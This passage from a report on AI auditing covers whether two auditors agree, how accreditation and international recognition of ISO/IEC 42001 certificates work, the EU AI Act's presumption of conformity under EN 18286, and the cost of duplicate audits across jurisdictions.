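Some auditors think AI needs better criteria more than it needs a new procedure, since accountants already have a procedure in ISAE 3000. Lam and colleagues based their method largely on financial auditing, and Sewandono's interviewees worked much as IT auditors do. Sewandono also compared the 14 AI frameworks with four standards and frameworks that IT auditors commonly use. The four did not cover subjects such as fairness, explainability and environmental impact. These gaps are mostly in the criteria rather than in the procedure.

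Mökander and colleagues agree only in part. They think that existing methods for auditing an organisation also suit AI developers, but that methods for testing the technology need "significant modifications". An auditor who tests software for reading X-rays knows what the software is for and can check its answers, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose and may develop abilities its developer did not expect. They also doubt that any one procedure could capture every ethical risk.

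Both sides have a point, because "procedure" covers both running an audit and choosing what to test. ISAE 3000 and similar standards are good guides to accepting a client, planning the work, judging evidence and reporting a conclusion. They give an accountant little help in deciding which questions to put to a chatbot. An accountant sampling invoices can start from a complete list, but nobody can list every question people will ask a chatbot. Once the chatbot is in use, its records are a reasonable substitute for that list, as in the insurance example. Before release, the auditor has to predict how people will use it.

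Some tests also miss problems that nobody thought to look for. Sewandono describes an algorithm that the Dutch education agency used to select students for fraud checks on their grants. It had no data on ethnicity, but it relied on details such as whether students lived with relatives other than their parents, and it disproportionately selected students from minority groups. Monitoring software that compares only the groups in its data would have missed this, so an auditor needed to know something about Dutch families as well as statistics.

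#### Criteria hidden in the tools

Software for testing AI may have built-in criteria. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by the research organisation World Privacy Forum that many popular fairness tools apply the US four-fifths rule. An auditor in Germany using one of these tools could apply an American rule of thumb without meaning to. A tool intended for several countries should report the selection rates and let the auditor supply the threshold.

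New criteria may also require evidence that nobody kept. Waltersdorfer and colleagues based their plan for continuous auditing on two projects. In one, a government agency used AI to extract information from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to know how confident the system was about each type of information over time. In the other, small health companies stored patients' data on a shared platform, and auditors wanted to know whether the software had checked for consent before collecting data, which confidence scores would not show.

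The teams in both projects refined their questions repeatedly as they worked out what to record. An auditor who applies a different law a year later may find that the evidence it requires no longer exists. Companies that expect audits under several laws should therefore find out before launching a system what evidence each law requires, even if they leave the rest of the audit until later.

Auditors could share the general steps of an audit now. Shared tests will take longer, and auditors would probably have to develop them for one type of system at a time, starting with uses where people can agree on what counts as an error.

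### Would two auditors reach the same result?

A common procedure is much more useful if different auditors get the same result with it. The papers proposing the criterion audit, Sewandono's framework, the three-layer approach and TAIP don't test whether auditors would. Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same system and criteria to audit separately, then comparing their conclusions.

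The percentage of criteria on which two auditors agree can overstate how consistent their judgements are. Suppose two auditors judge the same 100 criteria and each finds ten failures, but only five of the failures are the same. They agree on 90 criteria, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

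Running the experiment in two ways would help. In the first, both teams receive the same file of evidence, so any disagreement comes from their judgement. In the second, each team collects its own evidence, which tests the whole procedure. If teams agree in the first version but not in the second, they need better rules for gathering evidence, and more training in judgement would help little.

There is some indirect evidence that auditors could disagree a lot. New York's Comptroller and the city's department reached very different results when they checked whether companies had obeyed the hiring law, a task that should be easier than judging an AI system. Lam and colleagues also report that AI auditors have to make many judgement calls, with little training except what they pick up on the job.

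Lam and colleagues also worry about "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to pass it. This helps only if auditors reach different conclusions, so a study of how much auditors agree would also show how much a company could gain by shopping around.

High agreement between auditors would not be enough to show that a procedure works, because a very detailed procedure can lead every auditor to the same wrong answer. In New York, for example, two auditors could agree on a perfect impact ratio for a scoring tool that gives most of the top scores to men, because the city's formula compares only the share of each group that scores above the median. Researchers could test for this problem by building known faults into a system, such as a bias against older applicants, and counting how many audit teams find them.

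## When will one authority accept an audit made for another?

A regulator that accepts a foreign audit usually has to trust it without repeating it, although there is little evidence that two AI auditors would reach the same result. For certificates, that trust rests mostly on accreditation, the formal recognition that a certification body is competent. The EU also has official standards that give a legal advantage to companies that follow them, but these standards cover what an assessor should look for and do not determine whose assessments are accepted.

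### Who checks the certifier?

Suppose a Canadian company that sells hiring software shows its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to a customer in Singapore, who has never heard of the certifier. If the certifier is accredited, three layers of checks stand behind the certificate:

| Who checks | Whom they check | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Certification body | The company | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation body, usually a national one | The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
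| Evaluators from other accreditation bodies | The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The accreditation body reads the certifier's files and watches some of its audits. The evaluators in the last row carry out peer evaluation, a term used by ILAC, which was the international association for laboratory accreditation until 2026.

Certifiers can also work without accreditation. Jose Costa of the Canadian certifier MHM Advisory warns on the International Accreditation Forum's news site that no independent body has checked the competence or impartiality of such firms (IAF, 2025). Costa competes with them, but his warning is fair, because ISO's rules on audit time and conflicts of interest protect customers only if someone enforces them.

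Accreditation has limits because each body checks only a sample of the work it oversees. An accreditation body might watch two of a certifier's 50 AI audits, and the certifier might have examined three of a company's 12 releases. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, and their evaluators may hesitate to be harsh with colleagues who will later evaluate them.

Nobody in this chain has to test the hiring model. Accreditation can also support product assessments. Before ISO published the standard, Canada's accreditation body ran a pilot with one track for management systems and another for AI products and services.

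### How far does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate travel?

Accreditation bodies sign international arrangements to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the arrangement for certification until the end of 2025. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) then took over from both the IAF and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), according to *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark*, a notice from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS.

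An arrangement of this kind does not cover every standard automatically. IAF's *Annex 1* divides the scope into five levels. The first is the standard for accreditation bodies, and the next two define the type of work, such as certifying management systems. The fourth contains the rules for a particular subject, where ISO/IEC 42006 would fit, and the fifth contains the standard that companies must meet, where ISO/IEC 42001 would fit. A body recognised for quality management therefore still needs separate recognition for AI.

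In 2025 the IAF added anti-bribery and compliance management systems to its recognition arrangement, but IAF's *GA Resolutions* record no such addition for AI. The anti-bribery standard, which dated from 2016, took about nine years to enter the arrangement, and the compliance standard took about four. Accreditation bodies then had to join separately for each subject, and the resolutions list 24 that joined for anti-bribery and three for compliance.

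Asia and the Pacific moved sooner. APAC (2026), the region's association of accreditation bodies, listed AI management systems among its recognised scopes as of September 2025. Canada and Singapore both belong to it, so the hiring company's certificate has a good chance of being accepted in Singapore if both countries' accreditation bodies have joined for that scope. The company should check Global ACI's current list before promising a customer elsewhere that the certificate will be accepted.

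Some certifiers seek several accreditations instead. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that it could certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 under British, Dutch and American accreditation. Holding all three would add little if every customer accepted any one of them, though BSI was also the first to hold all three and may have wanted the publicity.

Even if Global ACI's arrangement had full coverage, it would not bind a regulator. DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, explains that the arrangement leads to mutual recognition only if World Trade Organization members refer to it in law, or if the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it in a contract. A customer in Singapore can accept a Canadian certificate at once, but a regulator needs a legal basis to do so.

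### How EU standards create a presumption of conformity

The EU has such a legal basis for standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the route:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a standard for particular legal requirements.
2. Experts in a joint committee draft it. Commission representatives attend the meetings but do not write the text.
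3. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. An annex links its clauses to provisions of the law.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the provider has broken one of those requirements. The Commission put this more strongly in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describing manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". But an authority can still win its case, for example by showing that the provider did not follow the standard.

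The hiring company could claim the presumption without an outside audit, by following the standards and assessing itself. An authority that applies the presumption has therefore accepted a set of criteria in advance, but may know nothing about the person who did the assessment.

#### The state of the standards

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission made its first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

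The first standard is now in place. It is EN 18286, on the quality management system that the AI Act requires of providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. The others were still in development in October:

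| Subject | Standard | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |

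EN 18286 is only one standard out of six, and by itself it is of limited use to a provider. According to the European Commission's 2025 request, the presumption of conformity extends only to requirements that a cited standard covers, so EN 18286 doesn't help a provider show that its training data are good enough. A company that makes facial recognition software also can't avoid a notified body by using EN 18286 alone.

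Developers of general-purpose models have no standards to follow. By October the Commission had not asked for any and had instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

It matters who shaped a cited standard because the standard changes who has to prove what in court. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission in November. Foreign regulators deciding whether to trust the standards also have an interest in knowing how the committees worked.

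### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove EU conformity

ISO/IEC 42001 is also a European standard, but the European Commission has not cited it. The Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions "not aligned" with the quality management system in the AI Act, and ordered EN 18286 for that reason.

According to *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), an ISO auditor asks whether a company governs its AI responsibly, while an assessor under EN 18286 asks whether the company's procedures keep each AI system in line with the EU AI Act throughout its life. EN 18286 also defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights.

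The table sets out their comparison, with the hiring company as an example.

| What the AI Act requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 supplies | What the hiring company would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing equivalent | A plan for the tool's conformity assessment |
| Design checks and tests for each system | Requirements for the company's process | Test records for the hiring tool |
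| Procedures for managing data | Controls that the company may leave out | Procedures for the tool's own data |
| Monitoring after sale | A review of the organisation's performance | A monitoring plan for the tool |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing equivalent | A procedure for telling the authorities |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing equivalent | Someone responsible for answering them |

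The verdict on incidents is slightly harsh, because one of ISO's 38 controls calls for a plan to tell users about incidents. But a company can leave that control out, and telling users does not fulfil a duty to tell the authorities.

#### What the company can reuse

Naderi and colleagues find a high overlap on scope, leadership, planning, staff, documents, internal audits and improvement. The hiring company could therefore reuse its organisation chart, training records and internal audit programme. The overlap is weakest in the controls on individual products. This is their own assessment, and they work for BSI, which sells certification and has an interest in its ISO customers feeling well prepared. The finding is still plausible, because an organisation chart is equally useful to both assessors.

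An EU assessor should still check the date and scope of each document. The ISO certificate might cover only the company's Toronto office while a team in Montreal trains the hiring model. The staff training records would then be genuine but would not cover the Montreal team.

EN 18286 doesn't cover product conformity assessment or all of risk management, so a company that follows it fully must still show that its tool meets the Act's other requirements. Companies without high-risk systems can use it too, but a certificate would then mean much less. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an assessor could apply about 47% of its clauses to such a company as written and 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16% depend on legal duties the company doesn't have.

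### Four degrees of acceptance

When the hiring company shows an EU assessor its old training records, the assessor accepts very little, because the judgement remains the assessor's own. Authorities can accept more than that:

| Degree | What the second authority accepts | What it still does |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing evidence | Documents and test results | Judges them against its own criteria |
| Relying on another auditor's work | Checks that the first auditor has completed | Reviews their quality and reaches its own conclusion |
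| Recognising the auditor | The auditor's competence and independence | Decides which criteria the auditor must apply |
| Recognising the conclusion | The result | Nothing, unless it has reason to doubt the result |

The records that carry over from ISO/IEC 42001 to EN 18286 are a real case of reusing evidence.

One example of an organisation relying on another's work comes from accreditation generally, not AI. When Global ACI replaced the IAF and ILAC, some peer evaluations of accreditation bodies were unfinished. The IAF and ILAC jointly recommended that Global ACI recognise the work already done and continue from the same stage. Otherwise, evaluators would have had to repeat their colleagues' recent visits.

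Under a transitional rule, the EU recognises notified bodies that already assess medical devices as auditors of the AI in those devices. They must apply the AI Act's requirements to that AI, so the EU accepts their competence without relying on any conclusion they reached under the older rules.

The EU has the best example of authorities accepting the conclusion of an audit done in another country. A company that makes facial recognition software chooses one notified body, and that body's certificate lets the company sell the software in every member state. This works because all 27 countries apply the same law and can challenge a notified body that does poor work.

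Accepting an audit from another country is riskier when the two countries' laws differ. The EU would only have to trust the competence and independence of Canadian auditors if they assessed the hiring tool against the AI Act. If they assessed it against Canadian rules, the EU would also have to accept that those rules protect applicants well enough.

### US states and trade agreements

Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, but the frontier laws in California and New York do not. For now, developers therefore have no second compulsory state audit that the Illinois one could replace.

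Officials in those states could still use the evidence. If an auditor in Illinois found that a developer had tested a model as it promised in its safety framework, that finding would be relevant wherever the developer had made the same promise.

Legal recognition would be harder to get. A developer would receive the benefit that California's SB 813 offers in a lawsuit only if its Illinois auditor had also followed a standard identified under that law. From 2029, the auditor might also have to register in California. The practical solution is to plan one audit for both states and have the auditor write two conclusions.

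Colorado's original AI Act came closer to accepting an outside standard, because it let companies base a legal defence on following ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework. But it did not bind the state to an auditor's conclusion.

Between countries, a trade agreement can supply the legal reference that DAkkS describes. UKAS presents mutual recognition as a way to remove technical barriers to trade. A company should check what such an agreement covers, because one for medical devices may predate the AI Act. It might let a foreign body check a scanner's electrical safety for the EU market but not the AI that reads the scans. Contracts are quicker to change than trade agreements, and a bank could tell suppliers that it accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from any certifier accredited by a member of Global ACI.

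### Is a second audit worth the cost?

Suppose the hiring company sells its tool in six countries, and each requires an audit that takes 20 days. The auditors spend 12 of those days on work common to all six, such as interviewing managers and checking records, and the other eight on local requirements. Six separate audits take 120 days. If the countries accepted one another's audits of the common part, the auditors would do that work only once, and the total would fall to 12 + 6 × 8 = 60 days.

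The time saved matters most because skilled AI auditors are scarce. They could spend the other 60 days on companies that nobody has audited. Dhiman argues that separate programmes also duplicate controls and fragment accountability within a company, which can leave three teams each maintaining a different inventory of the same AI systems.

People's rights differ between jurisdictions, which is a good reason to keep some checks separate. Suppose a Canadian auditor finds that a tool for screening applicants shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. A European regulator can accept those figures if it trusts the auditor. It should still decide for itself whether the gap is unlawful discrimination, because a foreign auditor has no authority to decide what European applicants are entitled to.

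Recognition can also spread the faults of the weakest regime. If all six countries accept one another's conclusions, a company that expects to fail an audit in five of them can apply in the sixth. Regulators could guard against this by requiring the full audit report, repeating a random sample of the audits they accept, and suspending recognition when they find serious errors.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If a regulator repeated ten audits and found nothing wrong, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of the audits it accepted were seriously wrong. To bring that figure below 5%, it would have to repeat 59 audits and find nothing wrong. Few regulators will see that many AI audits soon, so they would learn faster by pooling their results.

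A second audit can also catch what the first one missed. There is some evidence of this from New York, where the State Comptroller's staff found possible breaches of the hiring law that the city's own department had missed. Suppose an auditor overlooks the fault in 20% of faulty systems. If a second auditor is equally good and works independently, both will overlook it in only 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

But the second auditor has to use different test cases. If both auditors test the hiring tool with the same ones, the second may miss every fault the first missed, and the company will have paid twice for one result. Each country that accepts the common work saves up to 12 days, and could use two of them to test the tool on applications from its own labour market, which a foreign auditor is least likely to have tested.
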